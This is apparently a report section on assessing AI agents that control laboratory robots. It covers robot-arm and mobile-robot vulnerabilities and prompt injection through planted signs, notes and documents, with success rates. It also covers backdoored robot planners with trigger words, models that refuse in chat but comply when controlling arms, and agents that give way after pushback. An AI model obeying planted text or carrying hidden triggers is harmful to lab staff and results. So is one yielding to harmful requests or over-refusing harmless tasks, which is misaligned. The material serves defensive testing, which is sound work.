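Laboratories already cooperate on a modest scale. Zhu and colleagues cite a campaign in which laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka made and tested more than 1,000 candidate laser materials. They think credentials like LAP's could work among partners who trust each other, but concede that nobody has the institutions to run such a scheme across thousands of laboratories. Partners can agree by contract who may stop a run, how quickly each side must report a break-in, and how long each keeps its records. After an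 accident, investigators will need both the customer's log of what the agent read and the owner's log of what the machine did, with timestamps from synchronized clocks.

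## Check the robots

Most laboratory instruments stay in one place, so people can learn to keep their hands away from the dangerous parts. But a robot arm moves through space that technicians also use and can reach the instruments around it, so a single wrong coordinate can cause a collision. A tester at the University of British Columbia changed a height in a script from 0.10 to 0.08, and the vial in the arm's gripper hit the platform and broke.

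Limiting an arm to a fixed range of coordinates prevents only some of these collisions, because whether a position is safe also depends on what the arm is holding, whether a door is open, and where the other arm is. The arm's firmware usually has none of this information.

### Which robots laboratories use

Laboratories usually use fixed arms that stand within reach of several instruments. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes the arms in two UBC laboratories. The Hein Lab, which automates organic chemistry, uses a UR3e from Universal Robots. The Berlinguette Lab, which works on materials, has a UR3e, a larger UR5e and an N9.

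Mobile robots drive between workstations, and some have an arm on top. Chemists at the University of Liverpool reported in 2020 that a mobile robot had run experiments in their laboratory for eight days. These robots can reach people anywhere on their route, so a fence around one bench does not contain them.

Humanoid and four-legged robots are rare in laboratories, and perhaps none run experiments. This section uses their flaws only as analogies, mainly for wireless connections that a laboratory's mobile robot might also have.

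### Two notices about laboratory arms

Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (March 2026) warned of a fault in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 of the company's control software. The screen could show a network service as disabled while it was running. Some services also kept accepting remote commands while a person was controlling the arm with a teach pendant, the handheld panel that an operator uses beside the robot. The arm could then move unexpectedly and cause serious injury or death.

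Universal Robots found the fault in its own tests, knew of no accidents and thought one unlikely. The arm leaves the factory with its network ports closed, so for an accident to happen, someone must have opened a port, an operator must be within reach, and an outside program must connect and command a movement. But in a laboratory run by agents, an agent's driver may need an open port, and it sends movement commands as part of its normal work. The agent could therefore command the movement by mistake, without any intruder.

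A second notice, Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), followed in May. It describes a flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, in a remote-control service called the Dashboard Server. If the service was on and an intruder could reach it over the network, the intruder could run software on the robot's computer without logging in. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who discovered the flaw, told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*) that an intruder could take complete control of an arm, which might endanger people, and perhaps go on to other robots and connected equipment. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) reported no known exploitation as of 14 May.

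Version 5.25.1 fixes both problems. A laboratory that can't update yet should block connections with a firewall outside the robot, because the screen on some affected versions doesn't reliably show which services are running. Only the March notice warns of death, but it has no CVSS score. A laboratory that follows only security advisories could miss it, so the person who receives notices should also subscribe to the manufacturer's safety notices.

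Universal Robots used to advise keeping the arm off the network unless the application required a connection, advice that CISA relayed in a 2018 advisory, but an agent always requires one. The company's current manual, *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, forbids incoming connections from neighbouring networks and warns that some of the robot's interfaces can neither authenticate nor encrypt communication. The computer that runs the arm's driver therefore has to be on the same network as the arm.

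### Mobile robots and humanoids

Researchers at Alias Robotics reported in 2020 that several mobile robots from another Danish company, Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), left the messages between their internal programs open to the network. According to GCVE (2020), a public vulnerability database, an intruder who could reach these messages could take full control of the robot. The flaw affected software up to version 2.8.1.1 and could be fixed by configuring the messaging software properly or patching it.

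The database entry lists scores of 10.0, 9.8 and 5.0 for the flaw, depending on who scored it and which version of CVSS they used. It also lists robots from other companies, including Enabled Robotics, as affected. A laboratory that buys a mobile robot should find out who made the base and its software, and follow that company's notices as well as the seller's.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a weakness in robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. Through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi, someone nearby could take full control of a Go2 or B2 robot dog or a G1 or H1 humanoid. The researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others. They first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published in September, after the company stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes. Víctor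 Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn Bluetooth off and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded a different weakness that appeared to affect all of Unitree's current models. Someone could alter a firmware update and the robot would still accept it. In August, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more flaws that gave full control of the G1 EDU humanoid, one of them from Bluetooth range. At the time, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not identify a firmware version that fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, was said to block the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. He praised Unitree for responding quickly this time.

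Modern Robotics & A.I. also summarises a new database of publicly disclosed flaws. Of its 255 robot-specific records, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, and the group behind the database judges that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. Only 127 of the 255 records have a confirmed fix, so a laboratory shouldn't count on getting a patch. These figures describe the robots that researchers chose to examine, and Mayoral-Vilches says that Unitree gets so much attention because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. The figures therefore don't measure how secure a typical laboratory arm is.

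A written sign can also misdirect a robot that uses a model to interpret camera images, much as a document can misdirect an agent.

### Safety functions that work apart from the main program

Industrial robots have safety functions that monitor the machine separately from the program that plans its movements, but each of these functions has gaps that matter in a laboratory.

| Function | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
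|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Stops the arm if it exceeds a set speed | Slow collisions |
| Force limit | Limits how hard the arm can press or hit | A needle, hot vessel or broken glass in the gripper |
| Protective stop | Stops the arm when a safeguard, such as a light curtain, detects a person | Anyone the safeguard can't detect |
| Emergency stop | Stops the arm when a person presses a button | Runs with nobody near the button |

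Universal Robots builds its safety functions to "Performance Level d", the second-highest of five grades for how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. The grade concerns faults, so it doesn't measure how well the robot resists someone who changes the settings on purpose. The company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that settings that don't match the risk assessment can leave people in danger. For example, an arm with its speed limit set too high can injure someone while every safety function works as designed.

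If the safety controller is properly separate from the main program, an intruder or a misaligned agent that takes over the main program can still move the arm, but only within the safety limits. A wired emergency stop will still work. Either can defeat these protections by gaining access to the safety controller or the settings it uses.

Mobile Industrial Robots' (MiR) *PSA-007* explains that MiR robots shipped before June 2020 had a default password on the safety controller. An intruder on the robot's internal network could have used it to disable the emergency stop. GCVE (2020) points out that the robot would have continued to navigate normally, so people might not have noticed until an accident. MiR's *PSA-003* covers default passwords on the robot's web interface, which could have let an intruder take control of the robot. Both flaws have a CVSS score of 9.8, but MiR rates the risk to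 customers as "critical" for the safety controller and "high" for the web interface. MiR's rating is more useful for a harm list, because people rely on the emergency stop when other safeguards fail.

Universal Robots' newer PolyScope X software has separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety settings. The safety password should not be stored on any computer that the agent can use. Universal Robots does not say in its advisory on the Dashboard Server flaw whether an intruder could change the safety settings, so a laboratory with an unpatched arm should ask the company.

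A mobile robot that staff can stop from a tablet should also have a stop button on its body. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix for them. One would let an intruder on the robot's Wi-Fi send it commands, including the emergency stop, and another would let an intruder cut off the real operator. If a laboratory robot's only stop button is on a tablet, a similar flaw could leave staff unable to stop it.

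Before an agent gets control, a technician should press each emergency stop and trigger each safeguard during a slow movement with an empty gripper. The technician should also check, first from outside the arm's reach, that the arm does not carry out remote commands while somebody is using the teach pendant.

### What ISO 10218 asks about cybersecurity

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with other equipment for a particular job. In a university laboratory, the integrator may be the graduate student who installs the robot.

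The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, had no cybersecurity requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. If the assessment finds that a threat could create a risk, they must secure the robot's communications, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols. The handbook must describe the protections against unauthorised access and the measures the owner has to take.

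The new edition also covers ways to check whether safety settings have changed, such as a checksum, a short code that changes when the settings do. A laboratory can record the checksum after the safety tests and confirm that it still matches before each unattended run. If it doesn't, the run should wait until someone finds out who changed the settings. Staff should still repeat the physical tests from time to time, because an intruder who controls the screen might be able to display the old code.

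ISO (2025) limits the cybersecurity requirements in Part 1 to matters that affect robot safety, so compliance is weak evidence that an intruder couldn't steal results. The contents list in the ISO (2025) preview of Part 2 includes cybersecurity, remote control and "single-point-of-control" among the integrator's subjects. Single point of control means that only one source can command the robot at a time, the protection that failed in the case described in the March notice.

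Part 2 excludes medical robots, but laboratory automation does not count as medical (ISO, 2025). Part 2 also leaves out several hazards common in laboratories, including acids, explosive atmospheres, dangerous radiation and the movement of mobile platforms. It assumes that the people present are working adults, which may not be true in a teaching laboratory. An assessor who receives a certificate should check which edition it refers to, then go through the harm list for dangers the standard leaves out.

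ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for people to work beside. An arm that is safe when carrying a plastic plate may be dangerous when carrying a scalpel.

### Rules that span several devices

Robot safety functions mainly protect people, so an arm can stay within its speed and force limits and still break a glass door. RABIT, a system that UBC researchers developed with the Hein Lab and presented in 2024, checks for such errors. They designed it to catch inexperienced programmers' mistakes and did not test it with AI agents or intruders.

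The researchers took the rules from three months of recorded commands, interviews with chemists, and checks already in the laboratory's scripts. When the chemists disagreed with a rule inferred from the records, the researchers used the chemists' version. They ended up with 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule forbids the arm from entering a device whose door is closed. A Hein Lab rule allows a container into the centrifuge only if it has a stopper.

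RABIT records each device's state, such as whether a door is open or the gripper is holding something. Every action has conditions that must be true beforehand and an expected result. If a script sends the arm into the dosing device, which weighs out powder, without first opening the door, RABIT stops the experiment before the arm moves. After an allowed command runs, RABIT compares the devices' reported state with the expected one and stops the experiment if they differ.

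The researchers tested RABIT in three stages:

- **Simulation** is fast and can't break anything. They extended the UR3e's simulator with boxes that represent the other devices, so that it could check the arm's whole path for collisions.
- **The test bed** had two cheap robot arms and models of the instruments, some of them cardboard. Here they could run dangerous scripts and test cases that the simulator did not cover, such as two arms moving together.
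- **Production** meant the Hein Lab's real equipment, where results are the most accurate and mistakes cost the most.

A collaborator then played a naive programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the researchers improved it, and 13 with the simulator. The later figures make RABIT look more effective than it is, because the researchers improved it after seeing what it had missed. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as a prediction for other laboratories.

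RABIT caught all six errors that could have broken expensive equipment, including those involving the dosing device's door. At first it missed the broken vial because it did not account for the length of an object in the gripper. It also missed a collision between the two arms. Each arm had its own coordinate system, and converting them to a shared one gave an average error of 3 centimetres, so the researchers instead let only one arm move at a time or put a virtual wall between the arms.

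It could not tell when the arm had failed to pick up a vial, because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it. The experiment continued without the vial. A sensor in the gripper may help more here than another rule. One test-bed arm also silently skipped a position it could not reach, an error that only the simulator caught. Skipping the position could send the arm straight into an object that the position was meant to avoid.

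RABIT gave no false alarms in these tests, which matters because concern about them was part of the reason staff at the Berlinguette Lab had stopped using safety sensors. The basic checks added about 0.03 seconds to a command, but the simulator added about two seconds, mostly because it opened a graphical display each time. One Hein Lab researcher needed about three hours to describe the equipment, and the developers spent another four correcting the entries, including a coordinate with the wrong sign. Such an error can make a safety rule protect the wrong place, so a second person should check the entries against the real bench.

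RABIT checks only the commands in the laboratory's Python scripts. When it stops an experiment, it may leave the arm holding a volatile chemical where someone could bump into it. RABIT also does not detect people, so a technician who leans across the bench during a permitted movement still depends on the arm's own safety functions.

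## Test whether other people can misdirect the agent

An intruder who can't get into the robot arm's controller may still be able to make the agent send it a harmful command, because the agent already has permission to move the arm.

Other people can misdirect the agent in three ways, and each needs a different kind of access. Prompt injection, with planted text or images, requires only a way to put a document, label or sign in front of the agent. Altering the model before the laboratory receives it requires access to the model's training or training data. Anyone with a login can also ask the agent for something harmful. A laboratory has to test all three, because a model that ignores a planted note may still carry out a harmful request if a user insists.

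### What a laboratory agent reads

The assessor can start from the data-flow diagram and list everything with an arrow into the agent.

| Content | Who could plant something in it | What the laboratory can check |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols and scientific papers | Anyone who can publish a paper or edit a shared file | Whether the agent runs protocols only from a store that few people can edit |
| Manuals and web pages | The manufacturer, or whoever controls the website | Whether the agent uses a reviewed copy or searches the web during a run |
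| Device and tool descriptions | Whoever wrote the driver or can edit its tags | Whether the text matches the version that staff reviewed |
| Labels, screens and signs in camera view | Visitors, technicians, customers who send samples | Whether the agent needs to read free text from the image |
| Instrument output, error messages and file names | Anyone who can name a sample or control the instrument | Whether the driver passes on free text or only numbers and fixed codes |
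| Notes from earlier runs and other agents | Anyone who misled the agent that wrote them | Whether an old note can start a new action |

A research agent has to read text written by outsiders, because that is much of its job. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that text planted in a dataset's notes could lead an agent to leave out some of the data without telling anyone. Somebody might then believe the wrong result, even though no equipment was damaged.

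Tool descriptions can also be used to influence an agent for legitimate purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows MCP tool descriptions can guide AI model behavior* (2025) describes research by the security company Tenable into using them for logging and security as well as for attacks.

### Signs that misled cars, drones and a sorting robot

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could redirect vehicles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and InternVL, an open model. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts in drone object tracking, 81.8% in driving and 72.8% in choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing. In a flight simulator, the drone always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof. It then landed there in 92% of runs.

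The researchers also tested a small real car with a second vehicle blocking its way. Using images from the car's camera, GPT-4o wrongly ordered the car forward about 4% of the time with no sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside that vehicle. InternVL did so 17%, 54% and 42% of the time, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the possibility of a crash, but its instruction was still to proceed.

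These attackers did not tamper with the vehicle's software, but they knew its task and standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. A former laboratory employee might have similar knowledge.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested a task closer to laboratory work. It asked three models to plan how a robot would sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. A note on the table was either harmless or one of 20 misleading ones. The 5,670 trials used still photographs, so they measured the models' plans and no robot moved.

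Neither the harmless note nor the notes that looked like ordinary labels ever changed a plan. Notes that claimed authority over the robot worked most often. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were easiest to mislead when the operator's command spelled out the whole sorting rule, so longer instructions alone don't protect against misleading notes. The table shows how often the misleading notes worked with and without each of three defences.

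| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the same model, in a separate call, to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked every time, but a laboratory robot often has to read a label to find the right tube. One compromise is to let a barcode reader identify the tube, pass only the identifier to the agent, and mask everything else. This fails if the label is handwritten or if somebody has planted free text in the sample's record.

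In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. A laboratory that keeps such explanations can search them after an incident. Some commercial models return little of their reasoning, though, so investigators would have less to search.

### Separating data from instructions

Many developers tell their agents to treat whatever a tool returns as information, not as instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes such a policy, which says that text from a tool must not lead the agent to new actions, targets or data transfers that the user did not request. The policy is easy to add, but a model can disregard it. GPT-4o did so in the sorting test, where two of the notes still misdirected it every time with one form of the command.

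According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, and training them to give trusted instructions more weight reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which models from different families showed this weakness.

Laboratories have a further difficulty because some of what the agent reads is supposed to direct it. A protocol consists of instructions, and an error message that asks someone to close the lid should change what the agent does next. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method that includes harmless tasks containing such instructions, some worded much like attacks, so that the model learns to resist planted text without ignoring legitimate guidance.

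A laboratory can't retrain a commercial model, but it can decide which sources may direct the agent. An approved protocol might be allowed to add steps to a run, while a manual could explain a step but not add another instrument to the run. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. The agent can also read unfamiliar documents in a session where it can't change anything, like the "safe mode" in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), which allows only actions such as checking an instrument's state or reading a database. Somebody should read the agent's summary of them before it goes into a session that controls the equipment, because text planted in a document can survive in the summary.

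Attackers can also exploit an agent that heeds every warning. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) refers to attacks in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot stopped or distracted. Such an interruption could be the most harmful outcome on the list if the machine is cooling a reaction.

### Signed device descriptions

In LAP, the untested protocol design by Zhu and colleagues, each instrument has an "InstrumentCard", a signed description of its functions, physical limits and calibration. The signature lets software confirm who issued the card and that nobody has changed it since.

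A signature can't show that the card is correct. A technician could sign a wrong temperature limit by mistake, and a dishonest supplier could sign a misleading sentence. LAP would also sign measurement results, which would show that a result came from the right instrument but not that a sample name inside it is harmless.

Anthropic's announcement of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which also relies on device descriptions, mentions neither signatures nor prompt injection. A laboratory that uses MHS can substitute for signatures by storing a hash of each reference file that staff have reviewed. The harness should fail closed if a file doesn't match its stored hash, and the agent should not have permission to change the stored hashes.

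### A model altered before delivery

Someone who takes part in training a model can give it a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or signal appears. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this at Binghamton University with planners for household robots.

One study examined a common arrangement in which a robot uses a general model on a central server and a small add-on trained for that robot's job. The attacker either supplies the add-on's training data or tampers with the service that trains it, and doesn't need access to the robot or the central model. For the attack to work, someone must later get a trigger word into a command.

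The researchers altered planners built on seven open models, none with more than about 8 billion parameters. The altered planners produced the harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time when the command contained a trigger word, and behaved normally in more than 99% of cases when it didn't. In a household simulator, they completed ordinary chores about as often as unaltered planners. The researchers then ran a harmful plan on a real UR5e, the type of robot arm in the Berlinguette Lab, using a toy knife and a toy hand.

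Such a model would pass an acceptance test made up of ordinary commands. In a version with ten triggers, other words set off the harmful behaviour up to 2.5% of the time, so a tester who tried several hundred nonsense words might notice the behaviour, but a clean result would be weak evidence that the model has no triggers.

The laboratory can do more by controlling where its models come from. It should record who trained the model and any add-on, and on what data. If it trains an add-on itself, a second person should review the data. It should also store a hash of the approved files and check the files against it each time the agent starts. None of this is possible with a model that runs on a developer's servers, so the laboratory has to rely on the developer's controls.

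The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) called tampering with training data "underexplored" for robots and for agents that use tools. The Binghamton results are strong for small open models, but they don't show how hard it would be to alter a large commercial one.

### A second model that checks the plan

If tests can't reveal a backdoor, the laboratory can still check each plan before anything moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge plans. It leaves out objects irrelevant to the plan, then updates a description of the room after each step. This is meant to catch harm spread over several steps, such as putting detergent in a glass and later pouring the contents into a coffee maker.

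The researchers took 750 ordinary household plans and created harmful versions by inserting some of 91 harmful behaviours. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge read the whole plan at once. With the simpler check, at least 90% of the plans that each of six judge models flagged were harmful. But the share of harmful plans the judges caught ranged from 51% for Phi-4 to 96% for Grok-3-mini.

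PROTEA helped the three weaker judges catch more harmful plans, but the three stronger ones caught about as many as before and raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 93% to 69%, partly because the judge treated wasteful steps as dangerous. Nearly every plan in a real laboratory is harmless, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of the warnings there, and staff might start to dismiss warnings.

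All the judges had the most trouble with plans that threw away something valuable, such as keys or a phone. The laboratory equivalent is throwing away an irreplaceable sample. To detect that danger, a judge needs laboratory records that identify which samples are irreplaceable.

The method also assumes that the judge is trustworthy. If the judge has the same backdoor as the planner, or reads the same planted note, it may approve the plan. A better judge would come from a different developer and see only the user's request, the plan and the laboratory's records. Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves, so the test doesn't show how well PROTEA would work against a planner with a real backdoor.

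*SciTrace* (2026) describes a check for science agents that examines the proposed protocol and tool calls for hazardous reagents, unsafe settings and misuse of equipment. The check becomes stricter if an earlier stage raised a warning. This is closer to what a laboratory needs than a judge that relies on everyday knowledge, which may miss that two clear liquids react with each other.

### Users who ask for something harmful

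Anyone with an account, or access to a colleague's unlocked screen, can ask the agent to do something harmful. That person could be a student, a cloud laboratory's customer or somebody with a stolen password. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but mostly in chat, and the models may not refuse as reliably when they control equipment.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five unsafe tasks. One was to stab a doll. The other four, such as putting a pressurised can on a burner, were dangerous because of the objects involved. The models refused 73% of the time when users asked for instructions in text, but 18% to 25% of the time when the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on how they controlled it. It made no difference whether the models were told what the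 objects were.

Six of the models then controlled a real robot in 864 trials. They refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. Three of them also commanded the arm's joints directly, and refused in 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

Some models misidentified the object, and some named it correctly but missed the danger. Models agreed to put the can on the burner in 174 real trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. A few times, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll as a doll and stabbed it anyway. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, and the rest came at the start. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) proposes a check that keeps running during the task. This suits laboratories better than a check only at the start, because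 a hazard may not appear until the tenth step. Each of the five tasks was worded only one way, so different wording could change the exact percentages.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) is a benchmark with six laboratory tasks and five household ones. Its users mean no harm but give an ordinary instruction without noticing a danger, such as a Salmonella culture among the items they want put in the reagent fridge. Alt ran 11,480 episodes with six models, including harmless versions of each task for comparison. In the dangerous versions, the models acted unsafely in 14% of chats about an imagined robot and in 47% of runs with a simulated arm. For the laboratory tasks alone, the rates were 14% and 42%.

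The whole increase came from three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, stayed at or below 10%, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

Pushing back after a refusal is a better test of how a model handles hostile users. A scripted operator did this up to three times, without adding any information about the danger. Models that had refused gave way in 10% of the chat episodes and 22% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step, usually after the first reassurance. With step-by-step control, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed only 2 of 220 dangerous instructions outright, but it carried out 54 more after pushback. The OpenAI models never gave way, but they left about a third or more of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished,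 often because they stopped to ask where to pour the waste. Staff may look for ways around an agent that cautious.

The two studies had different results for commercial models. Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less once it controlled a robot, whereas Alt found no measurable change in the commercial ones. One possible reason is that Alt's models could look up a vessel's record, speak to the operator and use ready-made actions such as "pour", while most of Sun's had to interpret camera images and position the gripper themselves. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, accurate sample records would improve the safety of a laboratory's agent as well as its results.

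In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) came closest to testing a laboratory agent against a hostile user, although their agents controlled no equipment. They put four GPT models into five programs for scientific work and sent 50 requests to make chemicals more harmful. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plain requests on its own, but with 20%, 24% and 72% inside three of the programs. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model, complied no more often inside the programs than on its own.

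An automated attacker that kept rewording its requests did better. It succeeded with 2% of requests against GPT-6 Luna alone and 8% to 30% when the model ran inside the programs. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded with 2% and 38% to 60%, respectively. Some combinations of model and program were safer than the model alone, so nobody can predict a combination's safety from tests of the model alone. Language models judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the answers would work. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding software changes.

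A laboratory can also restrict what a user can start. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) can begin a run only within a campaign that a person has approved, and only through tools that keep a record. This stops a user from talking the agent into an unrelated experiment, but a user could still get approval for a harmful campaign that looks harmless. Anthropic says it is still developing its protections against misuse of MHS.

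### What carries over to a laboratory

No published study appears to have tested a working laboratory with planted text, an altered model or a hostile user. The evidence comes from vehicles, kitchens, simulators and chemistry programs without hardware.

Some of these results probably carry over to laboratories. Putting a banana in the wrong basket takes the same kind of decision as putting a tube in the wrong rack, which could swap two patients' results. Other results depend on the setting. A sign can't mislead an agent that has no camera, although a file still can. Models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash may resist printed notes better, but Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Luna suggest that a newer model may still give in to a persistent attacker.

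Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring proof of who gave an instruction works only in closed settings with a known set of trusted people. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond to strangers. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* lists such authentication among the defences the team plans to explore. A laboratory usually knows who may give its agent instructions, so it can require a login for every instruction, but it can't do the same for the contents of papers, manuals and customers' samples.

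The laboratory therefore has to run its own test, with simulated instruments or with drivers that record commands without sending them. To test planted text, the assessor can add a harmless instruction to each kind of content in the first table. It should be one that the agent has no reason to follow, such as adding a certain word to its report. The test should also include legitimate guidance, such as a real error message, to show whether the agent still responds to it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) counts both the planted actions that an agent attempts and those that it completes. A laboratory should do the same, because an attempt that the driver blocks still shows that the agent was misled.

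Each test needs many repetitions, since the same note may mislead the agent on one run and fail on the next. If the note never misleads the agent in 50 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. That is too high to rely only on the judgment of an agent that reads hundreds of files a week, so a dangerous machine also needs limits that hold after someone has misled the agent.

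## Test what the agent does when nobody attacks it

An agent that ignores every planted note and refuses every harmful request can still ruin an experiment through poor judgment. Agents have already misread faults on real laboratory equipment. There is also evidence, mostly from computer-security tests, that an agent may keep pursuing a task after warning signs should have made it stop.

### Mistakes on real equipment

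The clearest published mistake comes from Genentech's protein assay. Bubbles in the protein solution change the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the liquid-level sensors and distort the final colour reading. According to noze, Claude responded to a bubble error by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Genentech's researchers had to tell it that the fault was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less.

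Retrying was a reasonable guess. In the same pilot, Claude recovered by itself when the pipette failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid, and retrying a tip pickup usually does no harm. But here the agent retried without knowing what that would do to the protein. Similarly, QuEra found that Claude could improve the laser's recovery script but could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware, because it knew the equipment only through its software.

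After the researchers explained the bubbles, Claude retained the explanation for the rest of the run, and Genentech saved the lesson as reusable instructions. Such instructions cover only faults that somebody has already seen, so a technician should watch the first few transfers when a laboratory changes to an unfamiliar liquid.

Separate software can also examine the agent's proposed fix. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, describes a demonstration in which someone had left a plate or similar item in the wrong slot. Automata's scheduling software reported the problem to Claude, which diagnosed it and proposed a recovery, and the scheduling software then assessed the proposal. This probably works best for faults that the software can represent, such as a misplaced plate. A scheduler may have no record of other problems, such as foam.

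An assessor can test without any hardware whether the agent retries commands when it shouldn't. The laboratory needs drivers that record commands without sending them for its prompt-injection tests, and the same drivers can return simulated errors. Useful errors are ones where a retry would make matters worse, such as foam, a jammed plate, or a lost reply from a pump that may already have added acid. The assessor counts how often the agent repeats the command before it changes its approach or asks for help.

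### A discarded plate

The Carnegie Mellon agent was doing what its designers intended when it discarded a plate and halved the top concentration, though this could look like a mistake. The team was using a coloured dye in place of a drug, and the agent rejected the first curve because its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was below 0.9.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay that compares the pilots' published accounts, points out that the team designed the agent to judge the curve and adjust the range. An expert would probably have made the same choice. The essay objects that the agent held three permissions at once: to decide whether a measurement was good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the experiment. The published account does not explain how the team set the limits of each.

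Discarding plates whose data fit poorly carries little risk when the agent is testing a well-understood dye, but with an unfamiliar drug, a poor fit might reflect a real effect, such as the drug acting differently at high doses. An agent that reports only the plates that fit well would hide that effect while following its instructions. The laboratory can guard against this by requiring the agent to keep the data from every plate it rejects, along with the reason.

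### Four kinds of harm

The foam wasted protein and could have spoiled a measurement, but it didn't endanger the people or the robot. Checking only for collisions would have missed it. The assessor should therefore consider harm to people, equipment, materials and measurements separately.

| What suffers | Example | Does a limit on each command help? |
|---|---|---|
| People | The arm moves while a technician is reaching for a plate | Partly, by capping speed and force |
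| Equipment | The agent drives a microscope lens into a slide | Usually |
| Samples | Retries use up the only tube of a patient's blood | Sometimes, but each retry may be within the limit |
| Validity of the result | The agent changes a concentration halfway through a comparison | Rarely, because both concentrations are permitted |

Neither Anthropic's announcement of the pilots nor noze's summary mentions an injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because both describe a few early projects and neither is an accident record.

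Limits on equipment can also protect samples. Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, says that the limits in MHS prevent an agent from accidentally applying enough laser power to bleach a sample. But the essay warns that even a command labelled "read" may do harm, because some measurements use up material or expose a specimen to light. The assessor should classify commands by their physical effects, not their labels.

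A result can be invalid even when every machine works properly. Tetsuwan Scientific, an automation company in the MHS pilots, measured 9,143 dispenses of liquid to improve its predictions of pipetting precision. The essay reports that evaporation at the plates' edges caused about a third of the variation. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the company. Checking that each dispense had succeeded would not have revealed the evaporation.

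A laboratory can test for this by including samples whose correct values it knows but the agent doesn't. If the agent gets one of these values wrong, something in the experiment has drifted, even if the log contains no errors.

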